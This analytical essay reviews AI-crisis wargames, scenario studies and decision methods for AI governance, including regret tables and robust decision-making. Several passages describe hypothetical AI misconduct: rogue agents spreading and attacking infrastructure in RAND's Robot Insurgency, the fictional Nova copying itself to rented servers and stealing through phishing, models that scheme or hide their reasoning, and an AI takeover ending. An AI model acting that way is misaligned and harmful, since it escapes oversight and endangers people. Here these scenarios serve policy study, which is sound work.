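The biggest series is RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the American version, players usually act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

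1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the crisis, the world is much as it is today.
2. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared and agree on advice for the president, if they can.
3. The crisis takes a turn, usually for the worse, and the expert briefs them again.
4. They give new advice and look back at what they said the first time.
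5. In some sessions they also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from several sessions. They look for the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that players thought somebody should already have written.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so nothing the players decide in the first changes what happens in the second. Every group faces the same two problems, which makes sessions easy to compare. But the sessions can't show whether a response would have worked. If a group ordered half the country's data centres to shut down in the first turn, it would still get the same bad news in the second.

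In other exercises, events depend on what the players do. On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the United States in an invented crisis over Taiwan, in a game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played China. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and cargo software, and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. When the legislators spread their defences widely, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In later rounds it moved on to the commercial software that the legislators had left exposed.

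Fixed rules reduce the facilitator's discretion, but they build the designers' assumptions into the scoring, such as the decision to set the margin at three tokens rather than one. An opponent trained on past operations may also be weak at inventing new ones. CSIS nonetheless wants Congress to test draft bills against such agents, which could be an inexpensive way to find loopholes.

### What RAND's players asked for

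RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the number of simulations as "hundreds", without breaking it down by scenario. The table describes three of the American scenarios and one that RAND has since run in Europe.

| Scenario | The crisis | Sessions |
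|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China decides to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed that threshold and asks for government support. | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading worldwide. | 4 |
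| Viral Uplift | A virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. | 10 |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks on a large scale. Then a rival releases an equally capable open model with few safeguards. | 3 |

In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed the Chinese government, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted Washington and Beijing to work together to lock down networks quickly. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while sharing its network defences with China, so a wrong guess in the first turn could rule out the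 right response in the second. Players therefore also looked for "no-regret" options that would make sense whoever was to blame, including protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

All four groups wanted to switch off the infected machines, but none was sure that the government could do it. Players didn't know which systems were most at risk, or how officials would coordinate with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted off switches built into the hardware, since a remote switch might fail if the attacker controlled the network. In two sessions, players raised the drawbacks of putting such switches in so many products, including the effects on security and civil rights.

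They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would provide that back channel, though no evidence links it to the exercises.

Players disagreed more about public messaging than about most subjects. Some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. At least some players in every session argued that only AI-powered defences could cope with such attacks, and wanted plans to keep developing them. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that players asked for, none of which is a pause in AI development. If officials react like this to a worldwide loss of control,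 a milder warning shot is unlikely to make them stop AI development.

The players in Two Moonshots first had to judge whether China's timetable and the American company's claim were technically credible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the report on that scenario, found that players wanted the government to build up its own capacity to understand frontier AI, at home and abroad. Players often favoured helping American developers with capital and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data.

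Players disagreed most deeply about what it would mean to come second in the race to AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. The race model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND predicts this split. The first group thinks the gap between winning and losing, *A* − *B*, is large, and the second thinks the added danger, *c*, is large. The players had the same briefing, so their disagreement came mostly from what they already believed.

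In Viral Uplift, which had 119 players, officials and experts disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed biological weapons or only made familiar methods more effective, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after particular attackers. But they ranked better surveillance for new diseases as their greatest need, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short digest of the same report, adds that players thought containing such AI capabilities was probably infeasible, so they put resilience first, including vaccines and other medical countermeasures. This gives some support to the sceptics who expect a pandemic to take up everyone's attention without producing strict rules on AI.

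In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The European officials had an extra difficulty because the state in their scenario had funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. When an open model appeared, they lost the influence they had over the first developer.

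These officials asked for thresholds agreed in advance, and for international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. Both requests support Chatham House's case for drafting agreements early. The officials also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs would.

RAND has also begun to study how businesses and civil society could reduce AI risks when the state is too slow. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews and five exercises.

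### Games with rivals in the room

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that its organisers ran 43 times between 2020 and 2024, teams represent rival governments and technology companies. They develop AI, make deals and decide whether to keep them. In an exercise where everyone plays a member of the same government's security committee, the players can argue about China for two hours without anyone representing it.

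Gruetzemacher (2024) describes some recurring themes in the games. International agreements emerged but then came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, since a lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal the technology. An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game dramatically, so the players' early strategies were a poor guide to how it would end.

The AI Futures Project also runs games in which players take roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company and the AIs themselves. It had held about 25 by the time it published *AI 2027*. One player has described a pause led by the United States that succeeded and a pause led by China that failed. A plausible reason is that a country in the lead gives something up by offering to stop, while a country that is behind can look as if it only wants time to catch up. But with one example of each, chance or the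 players' personalities could explain the difference just as well.

These games are not independent evidence for the group's written scenarios, although Kokotajlo has cited them in defence of one. The same organisation designs the games and writes the scenarios, and people who choose to play a game about superintelligence probably find superintelligence more plausible than the average official does.

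A Canadian workshop produced much stronger support for restraint. On 26 March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, built the discussion on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. From these they chose five futures for 2030:

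- AI progress stalls, and current systems spread through the economy.
- AI becomes much stronger and mostly does what users want, but society becomes fragile as it hands over more decisions.
- Two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- A single actor controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that somebody has built.

One recommendation was that governments should stop anyone, anywhere, from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. Others were to limit AI's role in military decisions and to create safeguards against one company, leader or country using AI to take power. Another was that, if the United States and China would not cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements for them to join later.

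The choice of futures helps to explain why the advice was so restrictive. Three of the five involve superintelligence, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota picked the futures to draw attention to neglected dangers, without ranking them by probability. Canada also has less to lose from a worldwide limit than the United States, because it is not competing for first place in AI. And the exercise was a discussion, in which nobody had to make decisions under time pressure. The published report combines the participants' ideas with the hosts' background paper and does not necessarily reflect every attendee's views.

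### Information first, then old beliefs

Before considering either racing or restraint, RAND's players usually asked who had attacked, whether the company's claim was true, or how dangerous the model was. The study's design partly explains this. The Robot Insurgency briefing deliberately omits who was responsible, and RAND's analysts search the notes for uncertainties that players wanted to resolve. Players also risk nothing by asking a question in a game, whereas in a real crisis people might die while officials wait for the answer.

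In Intelligence Rising, teams could get ahead of one another, and their agreements came under strain. Support for restraint was strongest in Ottawa, where nobody had to give anything up. The format may therefore affect the outcome as much as the crisis does. But the players also differed, and separating their effect from the format's would require running the same crisis in several formats with similar people.

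The US government's actions in 2026 only partly fit the exercises. After the Mythos announcement, the administration took eight weeks to order a review system, mainly to find out what new models could do. Players in Two Moonshots had asked for much the same in 2025. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department did the opposite and restricted Anthropic's models with ninety minutes' notice, while the company and officials still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The dispute would have been familiar to the European players, because the public had no trusted independent assessment to settle it. But no response in the exercises was that fast. RAND's format produces deliberation because it asks a dozen people in a room to talk, whereas a department that already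 has the power to act can simply send a letter.

The exercises also leave out officials' past dealings with companies. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic probably made officials harsher in June. Players dealing with a fictional company have no grudge against it and no executive there they trust enough to call.

### How much the results can bear

Exercises are most useful for finding gaps in authority. If former deputy secretaries can't say who could order a shutdown of infected robots, either the power doesn't exist or experienced officials don't know about it. Lawyers can find out which, and both problems are worth fixing. One group is enough to reveal either problem, so it doesn't matter much whether the players were typical.

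Claims about how officials usually react need far more evidence. All four groups in Robot Insurgency asked for a back channel to Beijing, but this is suggestive at best. Even if only half of all possible groups would ask for one, four in a row would do so about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The 43 games of Intelligence Rising can support firmer conclusions. If a given move had a 7 per cent chance of appearing in each game, it would be missing from all of them only about 4 per cent of the time (0.93⁴³). But even a pattern that held in every game would apply only to similar players under the same rules, and wouldn't be an estimate of what real companies would do.

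Exercises also cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers choose the scenario. RAND's team chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency because it thought the harm could be very large.

The makeup of the groups is another problem. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix also varied widely between sessions. Nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government. RAND found its officials largely through their work or interest in AI policy and through recommendations, so it probably got people who already took the subject seriously. The president, who would make the final decision, never takes part. CSIS did better in this respect by getting members of Congress to play, though it reported on only one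 game.

Facilitators can influence the results without meaning to, because they decide whom to call on, when to move the discussion along and how fully to answer questions. The options that the fictional staffs present also affect the results, since tired people tend to choose from the list in front of them. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between sessions to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did slightly different exercises.

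Players also have less at stake than they would in a real crisis. They feel some time pressure, but none of them will lose an election, a job or a relative. This can make them bolder than they would really be. Players in Robot Insurgency discussed counterattacks that ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Low stakes can also make players more generous, because a concession to China has no real consequences in a game. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, because there is no real crisis to compare with the exercises.

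RAND could answer some of these objections by turning the series into an experiment. Smith and colleagues already plan versions of Robot Insurgency in which players can trace the attack quickly, or in which infrastructure is better protected. RAND could randomly assign 20 similar groups, ten to the original version and ten to the one with fast tracing. If the second ten agreed on a response much sooner, that would be decent evidence that fast tracing is worth paying for. If they kept arguing about China, the players' beliefs would matter more than the missing information.

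## Comparing institutional responses under different assumptions

An exercise shows how one group responds to one crisis. To compare institutions, an analyst has to assess several of them under the same scenarios, and the conclusion depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about those scenarios. Two published comparisons state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to check how much those assumptions affect the conclusion.

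### Four trajectories and their ratings

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four paths that governments could take. Barnett and Scher are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI.

"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" compares four responses and favours an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments would build it now and later use it for a halt that might last decades. In a US national project, the US government would race to build superintelligence and use it to shut down everyone else's projects. Under a light-touch approach, private companies would stay in charge and the government would mostly help them with security. Under a threat of sabotage, the United States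 and China would each keep the other's AI weak by threatening to hack or destroy its data centres if it got too far ahead.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable world dictatorship. The halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every column, so Barnett and Scher can favor it without deciding whether war is worse than misuse. Anyone who rejects their verdict has to dispute a rating or add a column, most obviously one for lost benefits, such as medicines that arrive later. Barnett and Scher list slow benefits as a drawback of a halt but do not rate it.

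Most of the high ratings follow from a few assumptions set out in an appendix. One is that alignment is very hard, so a superintelligence would probably cause extinction whether an American or a Chinese team built it. Another is that defences will often fail against weapons designed with AI, especially biological ones. This explains the high misuse rating for a light-touch world, where very capable models are expected to become free to download. A third is that an American bid for dominance could lead China to threaten war.

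If alignment needed only a few years of ordinary research, the national project would be much less likely to lose control of its AI, but it would still provoke China and give one government power over all the others. The light-touch world would still have its misuse problem. A reader can therefore reject MIRI's belief that alignment is very hard and still dislike both alternatives.

The halt's low risk ratings assume that enough governments would agree to it and that inspectors could enforce it, which Barnett and Scher name as their most important assumptions. The comparison is lopsided because they account for likely failures when rating the national project but assume that the halt works. If a country secretly built superintelligence during the halt, the risks of war and loss of control would be much higher than "low".

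Their best reply is that they are asking for the off switch first. It would have three levels, starting with emergency plans for an escaped AI, then a pause of months or years, then a long moratorium. The United States could pause alone and negotiate while it was still ahead, but if its lead was small, China would have to pause at the same time. One of their roughly 400 research questions is whether a president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. The export-control letter of June 2026 is a partial answer, since it cut off users' access to two models within hours but did not stop anyone from training a new one.

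They also predicted in May 2025 that the light-touch approach would not last, because governments would step in once AI affected national security. The de facto licensing that critics saw in Washington a year later fits that prediction, though it could lead to a national project as easily as to a halt.

They are least sure about sabotage. It keeps the peace only if each side can detect and disrupt a dangerous project within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Companies would need security that keeps terrorists out but still lets the rival's spies in. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. If they also let each other's inspectors in, they would have built most of an off switch.

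### Five futures without a winner

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five stories with two endings each, which the centre's team developed from a filtered set of combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions. It contains no ratings and does not pick a favourite. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places the stories on two scales, one for the speed of AI progress and one for how few organisations control the most advanced systems.

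| Story | Main assumptions | What institutions do | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data runs short and agents fail at long tasks | Very little at first | Modest, useful AI, or a crime wave followed by a ban on publishing large models |
| Big AI | Agents work well under supervision, and computing power decides who leads | Washington moves towards restricting open models, and a few companies take over the market | Digital workers drive growth, or companies become too strong for governments |
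| Diplomacy | Progress is fast, and an AI escapes without causing a catastrophe | The United States and China stop the release of stronger models | A licensing treaty, or a pause that starts to give way |
| Arms race | Both powers see AI as a military asset, and neither can verify what the other is doing | Secret state projects | War over Taiwan, or a standoff between three blocs |
| Take-off | AI improves itself, and governments back national champions | Subsidies and minimal safety checks | Abundance with little human control, or an AI takeover |

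"Diplomacy" is the most useful story for judging a sudden rule. In late 2027 a fictional model called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Governments hold a summit within months. In early 2029 the American and Chinese presidents agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, a ban they choose partly because they can check it. Research continues inside secure data centres.

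The endings diverge for a scientific reason. In the good ending, researchers discover how to tell when a model is being deceptive, and six months later they have a general solution to scheming. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty. Under it, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects licensed companies, and those companies pay a 25 per cent AI tax. In the bad ending, developers switch to designs whose reasoning people can't read, and by mid-2031 both governments are letting the strongest models work on selected projects.

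Both endings start from the same institutions, and in the good ending the licensing treaty comes after researchers have solved the hardest problem, so that ending is weak evidence for licensing. In the bad ending, the release ban keeps strong models from criminals but also from outside safety researchers, who have to test their ideas on older models. A government planning such a ban could give vetted outsiders access from the start.

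In the Arms race scenario, China proposes a pause in July 2028, and Washington refuses because it could not verify one. This outcome follows from the team's assumption that verification was impossible. The scenario still supports funding verification technology early, as Plan A does.

The choice of advisers affected the endings too. The Centre for Future Generations consulted about 20 experts and excluded people with direct ties to industry. The team had expected an arms race to end in open conflict, but some of the feedback suggested that a long standoff was also plausible, so the team wrote both endings.

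Unlike the GO-Science futures, these stories already include governments' responses, so an official has to rewrite them to test a new policy.

### A worked example

A small table of invented losses makes it easier to see which beliefs matter. Suppose a government can choose voluntary testing, licensing or an international halt. It may be in a dangerous world, where advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless somebody restrains it, or a benign one, where a catastrophe is unlikely even without restraint. Each loss combines the harm AI does with the benefits people miss. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same world.

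| Option | Loss if dangerous | Loss if benign | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 80 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Licensing | 50 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| International halt | 20 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability that the world is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- testing: 80*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 75*p*
- licensing: 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 30*p*
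- halt: 20*p* + 45(1 − *p*) = 45 − 25*p*

Testing is best when *p* is below 0.33, licensing from 0.33 to 0.45, and a halt above that. People who can't agree on *p* can instead choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. That option is licensing, with a maximum regret of 30, although it isn't the best option in either world.

A weakness of the regret rule is that removing one option can reverse its ranking of the others. Suppose a court forbids voluntary testing, so only licensing and a halt remain. Licensing is now the best choice in a benign world, and the halt's largest regret drops from 40 to 25, below licensing's 30. The halt now ranks first, although nothing about either policy has changed. Anyone who uses regret to compare policies should check whether the answer depends on an option that nobody would choose.

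The comparison so far assumes that the halt always works. If it instead fails half the time in the dangerous world because some country cheats, and failure means a loss of 70, the halt's expected loss there is (20 + 70)/2 = 45, the same as in the benign world. Licensing's expected loss, 20 + 30*p*, is then lower than the halt's until *p* reaches about 0.83.

| Chance that the halt holds | A halt beats licensing when *p* is above |
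|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 40% or less | Never |

Two officials who both put *p* at 0.6 will choose different policies if one is certain a halt would be obeyed and the other gives it an even chance of being obeyed. Both expect a loss of 38 from licensing, but the first expects a loss of 30 from a halt and the second expects 45. If both give the halt an even chance, they will both choose licensing, even if one puts *p* at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. Beliefs about compliance can matter as much as beliefs about danger, though public arguments about AI are mostly about danger.

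Licensing can fail as well. If companies capture the licensing office half the time, and the loss in the dangerous world is 80 when they do, licensing beats both alternatives only when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.56. Its wide lead came from assuming that the halt might fail but the licensing office would not, which is the opposite of the mistake in Barnett and Scher's ratings.

### Robust decision-making

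Experts may never agree on *p*, and two worlds are far too few to consider. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND developed robust decision-making for such problems and described it in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts using this method start with a policy and look for the conditions that would make it fail, whereas in a normal analysis they predict what is most likely to happen and then find the best policy for it.

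1. Analysts and officials list the options, the uncertain factors and the results they care about, and decide what counts as failure.
2. A computer model runs each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, with no probabilities attached.
3. The analysts search the failures for shared conditions. An algorithm can look for a few factors, each within a certain range, that account for most of them.
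4. They revise the option to deal with those conditions and run it again.
5. Officials compare the options that remain. Only at this stage do they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change the choice.

RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly when the climate became drier while water imports fell and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then consider which steps to take early and which to hold back until those conditions appeared, without having to settle how likely climate change was to cause them.

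Advocates of using this method for AI argue that policy windows open suddenly, so broad preparation is more useful than a perfect plan for one future. They also think AI policy depends on too many factors for a few written scenarios to cover. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the right response could depend on whether the chip factories survived, whether Washington had stockpiled chips, whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and which country was ahead in AI. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. One proposal is an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to their own plans. Its proposer knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

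The second step is the difficult one because it needs a model of how policies lead to results. Water engineers can draw on long records of rainfall and demand, but nobody has measured how much a licence reduces the chance of losing control of an AI. Running a bad model many times only repeats its errors. A shared model could also lead many organisations to make the same mistake at once, or help AI companies predict what campaigners will do.

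A better place to start would be the narrower question of how much delay a cap on computing power would cause, which depends on a few growth rates that researchers can at least estimate roughly. A robust analysis could find which combinations of these rates make a two-year cap pointless, and whether also limiting chip production would fix the problem.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

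In the small table, testing does badly in the dangerous world and a halt does badly in the benign one. An obvious revision is to start with light rules and prepare to tighten them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for doing so. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Their argument has four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
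- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or which rules would suit them.
- A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well. Under their proposals, developers would report risks to a federal agency, and employees could warn the government about a serious danger even if their company had broken no law. The federal testing centre would get more money and a firmer legal basis, and private experts would join a reserve corps that officials could call on in an emergency. Some rules could bind companies only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model can help with weapons.

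These measures would place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea.

They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster. SB 1047, the failed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the leading reasoning models. It had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model.

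The essay came out in April 2026, two months before the government's dispute with Anthropic over a jailbreak. Officials with their own trusted experts might have quickly determined how serious the jailbreak was. But the Commerce Department already had the power it used, and better information would not necessarily have stopped it from using that power harshly. Winter and Bullock were aware of this danger and deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic.

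Their argument about money is less convincing. They say that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is still worth funding because the stakes are so high. The same reasoning would justify almost anything with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, including the strict rules they reject. They treat lost innovation as the only loss that matters, partly because AI might prevent a war or a pandemic and partly because restricting democracies could leave research to authoritarian states. The first reason increases the loss from a halt, and the second is that authoritarian states might not comply with one. Someone who disagreed on both points could accept all four assumptions and still want a halt.

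Winter and Bullock agree with Barnett and Scher of MIRI more than either side's rhetoric suggests. Both pairs want better tests, tighter security and governments that know what developers are doing, but they worry about losing different options. Barnett and Scher fear that chips and capable models will spread until nobody can stop AI development. Winter and Bullock fear that a bad rule, once adopted, will be very hard to remove. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, which supports Winter and Bullock's concern.

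Waiting reduces losses only if a warning comes in time. Suppose preparation adds 5 to the losses from voluntary testing, making them 10 in the benign world and 85 in the dangerous one. If a warning comes early enough, the government switches to a halt that holds, and the loss in the dangerous world falls to 30.

| Chance of a timely warning | Expected loss if dangerous | Preparing is the best option when *p* is |
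|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| 20% | 74 | Never |

Preparing beats licensing in both worlds if the chance of a timely warning is 80 per cent, but some other option is always better than preparing if the chance is 20 per cent. The case for optionality therefore needs a fifth assumption, that governments will recognise the danger while they can still act on it.

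### Choosing signs to watch

A sign is informative if it is much more likely in one world than in another. Suppose an official puts *p*, the probability of the dangerous world, at 0.3 and then sees something four times as likely in that world as in the benign one. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, and *p* rises to 0.63. An event equally likely in both worlds should not change *p*, however frightening it is.

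The same evidence of danger can justify different actions. At a *p* of 0.63, an official who expects a halt to hold should choose one, but should choose licensing if they expect the halt to fail half the time. Governments therefore need evidence about compliance as well as danger.

The Centre for Future Generations defined its nine questions in measurable terms, and several of them would work as signs. The last row of the table adds a sign about compliance.

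| Sign | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast | Take-off or an arms race | A company could keep it secret |
| Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations | More misuse, and a halt that is harder to enforce | Nobody can recall the model afterwards |
| Washington and Beijing each start a project of over $10 billion to outrun the other | Arms race | Either could hide or relabel the spending |
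| American and Chinese inspectors successfully test verification devices in each other's data centres | A halt or treaty is more likely to hold | A small trial may not work at full scale |

Some popular measures can't be used to distinguish between the scenarios. The centre's projections start with training compute growing 3.25-fold a year in Diplomacy and Arms race and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Epoch AI estimates the actual rate at 4- to 6-fold a year, a range eight times as wide as the difference between the scenarios.

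Other evidence already counts against the Plateau scenario, in which agents still lose track of long tasks in 2026 and progress has stalled by the end of the year. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, real agents pursued a goal for days. Officials can stop planning for Plateau as written and spend the time on the other four scenarios.

The most important signs may be hidden, because companies and armies have strong reasons to keep a breakthrough secret. Waiting for a public sign may leave too little time to prepare, so some expensive preparations, such as developing verification devices, have to begin before any sign is public.

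Officials also need to decide in advance how sure they must be before they act. In the original table, halting unnecessarily in the benign world leads to a loss 40 higher than testing does, and failing to halt in the dangerous world leads to a loss 60 higher than halting does. If those are the only two options, a government should halt once *p* passes 40/(40 + 60), or 0.4. Waiting for proof would make sense only if an unnecessary halt were far worse than failing to halt when the danger is real.

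### Whose losses the numbers measure

A fair objection is that the loss numbers reflect their author's values. A loss of 80 for voluntary testing in the dangerous world might suit someone thinking of a terrible accident, but it is far too low for someone thinking of human extinction and all the generations that would never live. If every loss in the dangerous world were ten times as large, a halt would be best whenever *p* was above 0.08, and would also have the smallest maximum regret. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover could reasonably assign a much higher loss to a halt in the benign world.

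A single number also doesn't show who bears the loss. Licensing might put a start-up out of business and barely affect a large company. Someone who fears that a government would use licences to punish its critics would assign licensing a higher loss in both worlds. Barnett and Scher use words instead of numbers, but their ratings also depend on values, because their choice of four risks reflects what they care about.

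Every method requires these judgements, but a table can show which ones decide the result. At a *p* of 0.4, the expected loss is 32 for licensing and 35 for a halt that holds. The halt becomes the better choice if its loss in the benign world is below 40 rather than the assumed 45. Nobody can judge the value of delayed medicine and growth that precisely, so an analyst should treat the two options as tied.

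Another approach is to have people with opposing values fill in the table separately, then look for options they all rate well. Reporting rules and better testing would probably qualify, since MIRI supports them and so do Winter and Bullock. But measures everyone accepts tend to be mild, and mild measures may not be enough in the dangerous world.
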